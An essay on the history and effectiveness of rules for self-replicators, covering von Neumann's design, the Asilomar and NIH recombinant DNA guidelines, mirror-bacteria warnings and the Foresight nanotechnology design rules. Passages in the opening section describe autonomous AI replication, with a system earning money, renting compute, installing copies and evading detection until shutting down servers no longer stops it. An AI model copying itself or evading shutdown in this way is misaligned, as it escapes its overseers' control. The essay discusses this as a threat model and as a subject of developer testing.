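# Rules for developing self-replicating technology and advanced AI, and whether they change practice

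## What self-replicators are and what kinds of rules govern them

A self-replicator is anything that can make a working copy of itself, whether an organism, a machine or a computer program. Examples include bacteria and computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers over a network. Since the 1970s, scientists, companies and governments have written rules for the self-replicators that people build or alter. The earliest rules dealt with genetically engineered organisms. Around 2000, a group of nanotechnologists wrote design rules for molecular machines that nobody had yet built. Since about 2023, AI companies, and later legislatures, have written rules for advanced AI systems, and some of these rules treat self-replication as a danger that developers should test for.

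### Machinery and instructions

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s what a self-replicator has to contain. He started from a puzzle. A machine that builds another machine must hold a complete description of it, plus the equipment to carry the description out, so one would expect machines to build only things simpler than themselves. Organisms plainly escape this decline. Von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), showed how a machine could escape it too, with a design in four parts:

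- a builder, which constructs any machine whose description it receives;
- a copier, which duplicates any description;
- a controller, which has the builder construct the machine, has the copier duplicate the description, inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it;
- a description of the builder, copier and controller together.

The builder follows the description as instructions, and the copier reproduces it without interpreting it. The description therefore does not need to contain a description of itself, which would need another inside it, and so on without end. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene. He also noted that a random change in it would usually be fatal but could sometimes pass to the offspring, so machines of this type could evolve.

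A self-replicator needs both machinery that can build a copy and instructions for building it. A robot arm in a car plant can't copy itself because it has no instructions for building another arm, and a printed blueprint can't because it has no machinery.

Von Neumann also assumed that his machine sat in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of elementary part floated in large numbers. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, points out that he left out fuel and repair. He knew that the choice of parts mattered, because parts that are too large and capable would assume away the problem of how a machine copies itself. Anyone drafting a rule faces the same difficulty, because whether a thing can replicate depends on what its surroundings supply. A virus, for example, carries instructions but uses the machinery of the cell it infects, and most people would still say that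 it replicates.

### Organisms, machines and software

Organisms are the most familiar self-replicators. In their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the nanotechnologists Freitas and Merkle (2004) observe that people have lived with replicators for thousands of years and depend on them, citing crops, livestock, yeast, cheese cultures and, since 1982, engineered bacteria that make human insulin. They conclude that there is every reason to expect this success to continue, but the record is more mixed, because many of the useful organisms they list need people to feed or shelter them, and disease viruses are also replicators.

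Machines are the least developed kind of self-replicator. No known machine gathers raw material and turns it into a complete copy of itself. Von Neumann completed a detailed design only for a simplified world, a grid of squares, in which one machine and its description took up roughly 200,000 squares. Nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. In the 1950s Lionel Penrose and Homer Jacobson built physical systems in which simple ready-made units joined up into copies of a starting arrangement.

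Self-replication is much easier in software, since computers routinely copy information. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first experiments with self-replicating software, which stayed inside one early computer in Princeton. Numbers on a strip of squares copied themselves into other squares under fixed rules, and over thousands of generations he saw cooperating groups, parasites and a succession of dominant forms.

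An AI system is also software, and it has three parts. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model. A supporting program loads the weights, feeds in text or other data, and connects the output to tools such as a web browser. The computers, usually banks of specialised chips, run both. AI self-replication means that such a system sets up a working copy of itself on other computers without human help. In von Neumann's terms, the weights and program are the instructions, and the machinery is the computers already in a data centre. The system therefore needs no factory to copy itself, but it can spread only to suitable computers.

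### Why a single release matters

The harm from most hazards depends on how much is released. A leaking tank, for example, can spill only what it held. A self-replicator can make more of itself after release, and its maker has no list of where the copies are, as a carmaker has a list of customers to write to about a faulty brake. A recall that misses one copy may achieve little, because that copy can start the growth again.

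If every copy makes one more in a time *T*, then a starting number *N*₀ becomes *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*) after time *t*. One replicator that doubles every two days goes through fifteen doublings in thirty days and becomes 2^15, or 32,768 copies, while a workshop that makes one a day has made 30. On day 10 there are only 32 replicators to the workshop's 10, but by day 20 there are 1,024 to its 20. Half of the final 32,768 appear in the last two days. Starting with a thousand replicators instead of one moves this growth forward by about twenty days.

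Copies that survive a clean-up keep doubling. If defenders destroy 90 per cent of the copies on day 30, the remaining 3,300 or so will be back to 33,000 in just under a week. To hold the number steady, defenders must destroy half the copies after every doubling, and to shrink it they must destroy more. Noticing the problem early makes clean-up easier, because on day 10 there are only 32 copies to find.

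### The early worry and the limits on growth

Fiction writers imagined machines multiplying out of control from the 1910s onwards, and scientists later took up the idea. One was the physicist Dyson (2002), whose *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil* reprints a lecture he gave at Birkbeck College, London, on 16 May 1972. He described an "egg" machine whose offspring would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities or raise chickens. He believed it would end economic scarcity if used wisely, but that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". He thought that people might strictly limit such machines on Earth but let them operate freely on the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, where they could not endanger living things. He assumed that the programs would always remain under human control.

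In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described an assembler smaller than a living cell, with an arm that places atoms and a reader that takes instructions from a molecular tape. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, one such device in a bottle of chemicals copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, there would be more than 68 billion (2^36) after ten hours. Drexler warned that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers", because tough replicators loose in nature might outcompete living things and destroy the biosphere within days. This prospect became known as "gray goo".

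Scarce materials, distance and waste heat would all limit how fast self-replicators could spread. Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) estimates these limits for "ecophagy", the consumption of the living environment by replicating machines. For the designs of the day, a shortage of sulphur might lengthen the copying time by a factor of up to 41. Devices drifting on the wind from one release site would need about 23 days to reach the far side of the globe, though many simultaneous release sites would remove that obstacle. Waste heat would be harder to avoid. Freitas estimates that ecophagy slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would take some 20 months to finish, and that anything faster would produce more heat and be easier to detect.

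He ranked people's readiness to stop the replicators as more important than any of the physical limits. This seems right, because the physical limits mostly delay the replicators, and a delay helps only if somebody is watching and can act. His figures are estimates for devices that do not exist, and they depend on an assumption about how much energy it takes to convert each kilogram of material.

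Freitas also thought that such devices would take long, deliberate effort to create and were very unlikely to arise by accident. Drexler later moved closer to this view. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued in a paper that year that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, though runaway ones remain physically possible.

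For AI systems, the scarce resources are computers, money and access. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of AI dangers, describes a system that earns money, obtains computing power, installs copies of itself and adapts to obstacles. Researchers call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). In September 2025, Grey and Segerie wrote that models still fell short mainly in passing identity checks, installing copies that last and overcoming realistic security measures. They thought a few more generations of models might close these gaps. After that, they argue, switching off servers would no longer stop such a system, and copies that evade detection would displace those that do not.

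The argument depends on copies continually finding computers whose owners fail to notice or remove them. Most suitable chips are in data centres, so defenders can start with the operators, who bill their customers and can cut them off. The claim that the copies would evolve also assumes that they come to differ, for instance by retraining themselves, because digital copying is normally exact and selection requires variation.

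### The vocabulary of AI rules

"Agent" is one of a handful of terms that AI rules rely on. It means an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own actions. Grey and Segerie define agency purely by behaviour, as steering reliably towards an outcome despite obstacles, so their definition doesn't depend on whether the system "wants" anything. Agency matters for replication because an agent with a command line and a means of payment may be able to rent a server, whereas a model that just answers questions can only explain how to rent one.

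A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Legislators often set the boundary by the amount of computation used in training. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer's rules require stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as securing the weights, restricting access or monitoring use.

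A company might combine these rules by setting its threshold at the ability to install a running copy on an outside server without help. Its staff then give an agent that task inside a sealed network. If the agent succeeds, the company must tighten security around the weights and restrict outgoing connections before it goes further. Such a test measures what the system can do if it tries (its capability), but not how readily it would try without being asked (its propensity).

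### Four kinds of instrument

Rules for self-replicators come in four legal forms, which differ mainly in who can enforce them.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional guideline | Scientists and engineers in the field, sometimes with a public funder | Colleagues, employers and any funder that adopts it | Loss of standing; loss of a grant if the funder made compliance a condition |
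| Voluntary company policy | The company | Its own staff and board, sometimes with outside testers whom it invites | Criticism and loss of trust; usually no legal penalty for the breach itself |
| Code of practice | Experts, companies and officials, often under a law that provides for the code | The regulator, for companies that sign | Loss of an agreed way to show compliance; possible action under the law behind the code |
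| Statute | A legislature | A regulator and the courts | Fines, orders or other penalties set by the law |

The boundaries between these kinds of rules are less firm than they appear in the table. A guideline is not binding by itself, but a funder can require applicants to follow it. Freitas and Merkle record that in June 2000 James Von Ehr, the head of the nanotechnology firm Zyvex, proposed that agencies fund advanced work only for applicants who pledge to follow the Foresight Guidelines, which are design rules for molecular machines. A company can normally rewrite its own policy, and it decides whether a test result counts as crossing a threshold, but a legislature can require companies to publish such a policy and keep to it.

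Codes of practice are easy to mistake for either neighbour. Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI models, which makes it look voluntary. The duties behind it come from the EU's AI Act, however, and a company that declines to sign still has to meet them by some other route. (The Act is formally a regulation, but it binds companies directly, as a statute does.)

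Only a statute can bind developers who have not agreed to any rules, but a legislature must pass it first. In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of possible standards for self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. The version that became law called only for a one-time study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. Freitas and Merkle, who had both helped draft the Foresight Guidelines, called for national and international law to prohibit any artificial replicating machine that could survive mutation or compete with living things for resources.

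## Containing organisms that copy themselves

The rules for recombinant DNA, a technique for joining DNA from one species to DNA from another, have the longest record. The joined DNA usually goes into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. Scientists first reported the technique in 1972. At a research conference the next summer, some researchers in the field voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the academy appointed a committee under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg.

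### The pause and the Asilomar conference

The committee published its answer as a letter in *Science* in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give a strain of bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that it did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. New DNA might therefore spread beyond the bacterium that first received it.

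The committee conceded that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would prevent some worthwhile experiments. Several of the eleven signatories, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had built recombinant molecules, so the pause would also restrict their own research.

Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so "universally" probably means that no breach came to light. Conditions also favoured compliance, because few groups had the technique, their leading members had signed the letter, and the pause lasted only seven months before a conference met to review it.

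That conference took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people came, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers. According to the organisers' summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), a central question was whether to end the pause. The participants decided that most experiments could go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated hazard, but that a few were too dangerous to attempt yet.

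The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, had meanwhile set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that Berg's group had asked for. The committee met right after Asilomar and adopted the conference's recommendations as interim rules. Drafting permanent ones took more than a year. Most people who wrote in about an early draft complained that it was too lax, while others thought it too strict. The committee eventually voted item by item to choose between three versions. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public meeting on the result in February 1976 and issued the Guidelines that June.

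### How the Guidelines matched precautions to risk

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) contains both Fredrickson's decision and the text of the Guidelines. The Guidelines banned using DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, transferring genes for potent toxins such as snake venom, spreading drug resistance to disease agents that did not acquire it naturally, and deliberately releasing any recombinant organism into the environment. All other experiments could proceed under a stated level of containment, which was to start high for each class of experiment and come down only when the assessed risk or the methods had changed.

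Physical containment (P) kept organisms inside the laboratory, while biological containment (EK) used host bacteria that would do badly outside it. Talbot, an NIH official, credits Asilomar with the idea of biological containment and calls it a major advance in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983).

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
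| P1 | An ordinary microbiology laboratory with open benches and good hygiene |
| P2 | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that throws up fine droplets |
| P3 | An inward flow of air through the whole laboratory, with open vessels only in safety cabinets |
| P4 | An isolated building or area, airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, and a shower on the way out |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut, with specified carriers for the added DNA |
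| EK2 | K-12 weakened further, with test data showing no more than a 1 in 100 million chance of survival outside |
| EK3 | The same weakness, confirmed by further tests that NIH had not yet settled |

To reach EK2, researchers could make the bacteria sensitive to sunlight and bile acids and dependent on nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory. The 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) standard applied to the added DNA as well as to the bacterium, since a dying cell can pass its genes to a neighbour. The standard was a rate per cell, so if someone spilled ten billion cells that just met it, about a hundred would be expected to survive with the DNA or pass it on.

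A hundred survivors would matter little if they could not compete. NIH expected that foreign genes would normally slow a bacterium's growth. In its example, a strain that starts as 90 per cent of a population but grows 10 per cent more slowly than its natural counterpart falls to one in a million within 207 generations, or between eight and nine days at one generation an hour. The argument fails if the added gene helps the bacterium, as a resistance gene does wherever people use the antibiotic, or if it lets the bacterium use a food source that competitors can't.

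In 1976, a researcher who wanted to cut up all the DNA from an adult monkey's tissue and insert the pieces into *E. coli*, called a shotgun experiment, needed either P4 with an EK2 host or P3 with an EK3 host. No EK3 host existed, so in practice the experiment required a P4 laboratory. Primate DNA required the strictest containment because monkey tissue might carry viruses able to infect people, and because a bacterium making a monkey protein would be making something close to a human one. Tissue from a monkey embryo was less likely to carry viruses, so P3 with EK2 was enough. DNA from a harmless plant needed only P2 with EK1.

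Researchers could therefore choose between better buildings and weaker bacteria. But NIH acknowledged that strains disabled to the EK2 standard might grow poorly even in the laboratory, and that some important research might not be possible with them. When the Guidelines came out, the committee had approved only one EK2 system.

The committee admitted that the grading was largely guesswork, writing that without data the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". It did vote, for instance by 8 to 4 to allow lower containment for embryonic DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates. The escape standard was the only part of the scheme that a laboratory could test by experiment, and it measured only whether an organism would survive, not the harm it might do.

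### Committees, grants and the gap they left

Several people and committees had to review an experiment before it began. The lead researcher wrote the safety and accident plans and trained the staff. A university committee certified to NIH every year that the facilities, procedures and training were adequate. The scientists who scored grant applications for NIH independently judged the containment level, and the national advisory committee certified the weakened bacteria. From 1978, each university committee had to include at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. The national committee, which began with only scientists, grew to 25 voting members, including at least six with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or public health.

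NIH could enforce these rules because it paid for the work. The other federal agencies that funded such research soon adopted the Guidelines for their own grant-holders, as Judith Johnson of the Congressional Research Service records in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

The NIH rules did not cover companies that paid for their own research. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, some of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached the floor of either house. A few states and towns acted instead. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the question. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of its members had known anything about the subject. After hearing more than 75 hours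 of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with a few additions.

### What laboratories did, and how the rules loosened

In January 1980 NIH set up a voluntary program through which companies could register experiments, ask for rulings and have new host bacteria certified. NIH agreed to protect their trade secrets. Talbot reports that many private companies submitted information on their work for approval, and Johnson reports that most of the industry had chosen to comply. This is better evidence of changed practice than the 1974 pause, because firms accepted outside review when they had commercial reasons to avoid it. But neither Talbot nor Johnson gives a count, and a company that ignored the Guidelines had no duty to tell anyone. Congress had also come close to legislating, so companies may have seen cooperation as preferable to a law.

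The rules were also becoming less strict. In June 1977 a workshop of experts in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH revised the Guidelines in December 1978, lowering most containment levels and exempting some experiments. It also added a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose a change, which NIH published at least 30 days before an open committee meeting. The committee voted, and an official then decided and gave reasons. Revisions followed about every three months. In July 1981 NIH exempted most work with K-12, the host in roughly 80 per cent of all studies.

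In April 1981, David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allen Campbell proposed making the Guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee eventually rejected the proposal, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that reduced the requirements but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. NIH was still amending the Guidelines in 2019, decades after the original alarm had faded.

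The amendment procedure may be the most useful part of this history for someone drafting rules today. NIH later judged the first version of the rules too strict, and researchers could get it changed through a known process instead of ignoring it. But all the main changes loosened the rules, so the record doesn't show whether the committee could have tightened them as quickly if an experiment had gone wrong.

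### Objections to Asilomar

Critics later complained that scientists had regulated themselves on a matter of public policy. James Lewis, writing for nanotechnologists in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (2009), agrees that they did but defends the choice. The organisers dealt only with laboratory safety, a question that science could in principle answer, and he thinks a broader meeting would never have settled that question. He wonders whether parallel public discussions of the wider issues might have softened later disputes, such as those over genetically modified food. The Cambridge episode suggests that lay people could have handled the safety question too, since the lay board there took about as long as an expert committee might have and arrived at nearly the same rules.

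The narrow agenda also left out deliberate misuse. The Asilomar participants set aside the question of whether the technique would make biological weapons more lethal. In June 1982 NIH's committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop such weapons but voted against it, reasoning that the 1972 international convention already covered them. That is a fair legal answer, but the convention is an agreement between states, and it did not give university committees a test for suspicious proposals. Containment levels can't fill this gap, because they are designed for people who want the organism to stay in the laboratory.

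The most awkward objection is that the feared hazards never appeared. Talbot writes that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm, and Lewis found no documented danger to public health 34 years after Asilomar. It is more likely that the risk was small from the start than that containment prevented harm, because most of the work moved into ordinary laboratories after 1981 and still no harm appeared. Lewis concludes that the scientists who thought at the time that the risk was small were right.

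The precautions weren't necessarily a mistake. Nobody had the data in 1975, and the precautions caused some delay and required some expensive laboratories. But given this history, recombinant DNA can't show whether this kind of rule would contain a self-replicator that was dangerous. That matters for later rules that borrowed from it, including the Foresight Guidelines, which cited Asilomar as a precedent.

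### The warning against mirror bacteria

In December 2024, a group of 38 researchers from ten countries called for measures stricter than containment for mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves, and life consistently builds its DNA from one form and its proteins from the other. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution can't produce one in small steps, but a laboratory might one day assemble one. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation had already awarded two grants in 2019, worth nearly $4 million together, to design, build and "safely deploy" synthetic mirror cells.

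In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that mirror bacteria could spread because other living things would fail to stop them. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut. The body normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria would have less food, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them, but *E. coli* and many other bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

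NIH based the EK levels on the assumption that an escaped organism would lose out to its natural competitors, but a mirror bacterium might have an advantage over them. Adamala and colleagues consider making it dependent on a nutrient absent from nature, much as NIH did for EK2, but judge this inadequate. The bacteria might evolve out of the dependence or someone might make an error, and accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories. Once a disabled strain existed, another laboratory could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

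They therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. Specifically, they proposed that:

- institutions should not permit research that aims at a mirror bacterium, and funders should say that they will not pay for it;
- nobody should make a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell;
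- governments should consider monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA, and passing further laws.

They wanted no new limits on individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs, and they wanted most synthetic-cell research to continue. They judged that the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. Some of them had had a long-term goal of creating such bacteria, and most say they were sceptical of the danger at first.

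Other scientists doubted that the evidence was strong enough to support this. The National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the group's follow-up organisation. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), report the views of individual speakers, not a consensus. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, including on how mirror organisms would compete with natural cells. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. Nicholas Adams, who co-chaired the planning committee, suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism. Douglas Cameron asked whether artificial cells of either handedness could be made safe, for instance by making them depend on an outside supply of every amino acid, which would be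 a return to biological containment.

These objections concern the confidence of the warning and the timing of new rules, and none is a case for building a mirror bacterium. The harder disagreement is over where research toward one should stop. Andrew Ellington proposed a possible red line at the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that makes a cell's proteins. He thought it might allow a mixture of purified cell parts to copy itself, which someone could then enclose in a membrane. Joel Schneider replied in effect that large technical hurdles might remain even after that step. Banning the mirror ribosome would give more warning time than banning the finished bacterium, but it would also restrict more research on useful mirror proteins.

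Funders have acted before the scientific argument is settled. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that several US funders have confirmed that they will not fund research aimed at creating mirror life, or have told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling it. The Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and the Royal Society of Biology have held meetings or talks on the risks. The scientists who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make a mirror bacterium. No laboratory can yet build one, so this is weaker evidence of restraint than the pause of 1974, when researchers gave up experiments that they could have started at once.

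Like the NIH Guidelines, a refusal to fund binds only those who need the money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the European Union and China have expressed interest in mirror-life research, though it could not verify how much either had spent. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that neither secrecy nor an agreement among allies alone would work, because the materials and skills are too widespread. It recommends that the United States begin by engaging the other major scientific powers, especially China.

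## Designing artificial replicators so that they cannot spread

The nanotechnologists who met in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999 were worried about molecular machines that nobody had built, so they could design in safeguards from the start, whereas NIH had to weaken an existing bacterium. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, hosted the meeting with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a related research body. Participants included Eric Drexler, Ralph Merkle, the law professor Glenn Reynolds, and Neil Jacobstein, who became the main author of the resulting Foresight Guidelines.

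Jacobstein (2006) recalls in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that the group was still debating whether to publish its draft when *Wired* printed Bill Joy's article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, alerted a wide public to the dangers of technologies that copy themselves. The group invited him to its next workshop, in May, where he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Version 3.7 of the guidelines went online in June and sets out the design rules most fully.

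### The central rule

The Foresight Institute's 2000 version of its guidelines has one absolute design prohibition: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The other design rules are softer, such as those discouraging evolution and recommending audit trails. The prohibition applies to what a device could do, regardless of where it is kept, so a replicator that could copy itself in a pond breaks the rule even if it never leaves a sealed tank. NIH, by contrast, let researchers use hardier bacteria if they worked in more secure labs.

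The drafters did not define what counts as a natural, uncontrolled environment. A landfill or factory drain would be a hard case, since either might contain artificial materials that a replicator could use. The drafters also set no test for compliance, such as NIH's survival limit of 1 in 100 million, so a developer and a critic could disagree about whether a device complied.

### Withholding parts and instructions

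A device needs machinery, instructions and materials to copy itself. Two of the Guidelines' safeguards keep either the materials or the instructions physically separate from the device. Freitas and Merkle attribute the safety of such designs to this separation, and they think it works the same way in biological and non-biological devices.

A "vitamin" is an artificial part or fuel that the device needs but cannot make or find in nature. An escaped device would use up its supply and then stop. Freitas and Merkle give the example of a gut bacterium from which researchers removed the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The altered bacteria live in the gut, where thymidine is available, but die within 72 hours outside it. But thymidine is a natural substance, so the bacteria could survive anywhere else that contained enough of it, which is why the Guidelines call for an artificial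 vitamin.

A vitamin fails to contain a device if the device can use a natural substitute, if someone redesigns the device to work without the vitamin, or if the vitamin spills. If each device used a thousand molecules of a vitamin with a molecular weight of 100, one spilled gram could supply about 6 × 10¹⁸ devices. A fuel that the device burns continuously would therefore limit its spread more than a part it needs only in trace amounts.

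In the broadcast design, the devices that do the building hold no blueprint. A central computer sends each step to all of them at once, for instance as pulses of pressure, and they carry it out as it arrives. A device that drifts out of the tank stops because it receives no further steps. Freitas and Merkle chose this design for their proposed assembler. They compare it to a living cell, where the nucleus sends out messages and up to ten million simpler structures build proteins from them.

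A remote off-switch would not give the same protection, because a device out of range would never receive the order to stop. The rules of the television contest *BattleBots*, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, instead require fighting robots to shut down within one second of losing the remote-control signal.

Anyone who captured the transmitter, or imitated its signal, would control every device in range. The Guidelines therefore also recommend encrypting the instructions so that no one can use them without the key. Freitas and Merkle report that Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the document and wondered whether cells had evolved something similar against viruses, which take over cells' machinery. Encryption would not stop someone from adding a memory containing a complete blueprint to a device. That would make it what version 6 calls an autonomous replicator,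 which carries both the machinery and the instructions for building a copy of itself.

Under another rule, meant to deter theft of parts, designers route the control signals through the whole device so that the section that builds things won't run if detached, though a skilled thief could still rewire it.

### Making copying errors fatal

Some replicators might have to carry their own blueprint. The drafters proposed encrypting it so that a single copying error would ruin the whole blueprint, because natural selection works on errors that change a machine slightly and leave it running.

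Consider a device whose blueprint has six steps, each written as a digit: 3 1 4 1 5 9. The device stores the blueprint in code. To code each digit, it adds to that digit all the coded digits before it and keeps only the last digit of the total. To read a coded digit, it subtracts all the coded digits before it. Now suppose the device miscopies the second coded digit, a 4, as a 5.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
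|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended blueprint | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Coded form | 3 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Coded form with one error | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| What the offspring reads | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

An error in the second digit of the coded blueprint leaves only the first step intact. In an uncoded blueprint, the same error would have affected only one of the six steps, and the offspring might have worked well enough to pass the change on.

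This toy code is too weak for real use, since an error in the last digit would spoil only that digit. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) describes the stronger code the rule needs, in which changing any single bit scrambles the entire decoded blueprint. An alternative is a checksum, a number the device calculates from its blueprint and compares with a stored value. Freitas and Merkle suggest using it as an activation key, so that a device with the wrong number stops building or destroys itself. However, a fault might disable this separate check. A contributor to the forum discussion *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check* points out that encoding the blueprint avoids this problem, because a device that loses its decoder can't read its instructions.

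Neither method catches an error that lies outside the blueprint. Chris Phoenix, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, gives the example of a badly built robot arm that tends to build the same flaw into the arms it makes. Yudkowsky compares such flaws to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, and doubts that they would drive much evolution. He imagines a flaw that happens to cut the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The faster replicators would need about 3,200 years of unobstructed copying to double their numbers relative to the ordinary ones.

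He chose that tiny advantage himself, though, and some flaws could give a replicator a far larger one. A reader commenting on the essay describes devices that keep copying themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If one device passed on a broken version of that circuit, its descendants would multiply without limit, with no further evolution needed.

The encryption rule also does not limit the number of copies. Perfect copies can overrun a place as easily as imperfect ones, so a device that follows this rule but breaks the central one would still be dangerous.

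### Termination dates and audit trails

Programmed termination dates stop devices that someone has lost or forgotten. If a designer reads the rule as one calendar date that all copies inherit, the whole family stops together. If the designer instead gives each copy a fixed lifespan starting at its own assembly, the family keeps growing as long as the average device makes more than one copy before it expires.

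Even a calendar date for shutdown helps only if it comes soon, since a replicator as fast as Drexler's hypothetical assembler would number in the billions within ten hours. The rule also fails if a device's clock breaks. If offspring inherit the fault, the shutdown date selects for it, because only devices with broken clocks keep running after that date. Freitas and Merkle note that plant breeders had limited success with a comparable safeguard, the "terminator" genes intended to keep modified crops from spreading their genes to related plants nearby.

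Audit trails address a different problem, which is not knowing how many copies exist or who has them. The rule is only that replication systems should generate such trails. A useful one would presumably record each copy made, which device made it and who authorised it. It can't stop a replicator, but it could show an owner that 1,001 copies exist when only 1,000 were authorised. It fails if someone builds a device without the logging function, if the record stays on a missing device, or if nobody reads the record.

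Each safeguard can compensate to some extent for the failure of another. A device whose clock had failed would still stop without its vitamin, and a secure transmitter would still stop a device that had found a substitute for the vitamin. But a single capable opponent could remove all the safeguards at the design stage, and Jacobstein concedes that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get round most embedded controls.

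### Factories that need no replicators

By 2004 the drafters had adopted Drexler and Phoenix's view that manufacturers did not need free-standing replicators. Drexler and Phoenix argue in the abstract of their paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, that a factory made of molecular machines could be highly productive even if none of its machines could move around, live off natural materials or mutate. Small tools fixed in place would make small parts, larger tools would join these into larger parts, and so on up to finished products. Jacobstein writes that a machine removed from such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb taken from its socket.

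This argument about design changed the Guidelines, even though nobody had built such a factory. Earlier versions had mostly covered how to make replicators safe. Under Version 4, which Jacobstein presented in September 2004, developers were to design manufacturing systems without replicators and avoid replicators elsewhere except in approved and controlled circumstances.

Draft version 6, of April 2006, limited the concern to autonomous replicators and allowed for other self-copying systems in medicine, environmental monitoring and security. The change is reasonable if the outside controls work, but under this definition a swarm that multiplies on broadcast instructions contains no autonomous replicators, however fast it grows while the signal lasts.

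Some people in the field suspected that the new position was partly public relations. According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil worried that the move away from replicators was largely political, and that people would still need them as a defence against malicious ones. Jacobstein partly accommodated this view by allowing for defensive systems. He compared them to an immune system, but admitted that an attacker might turn them against what they were supposed to protect.

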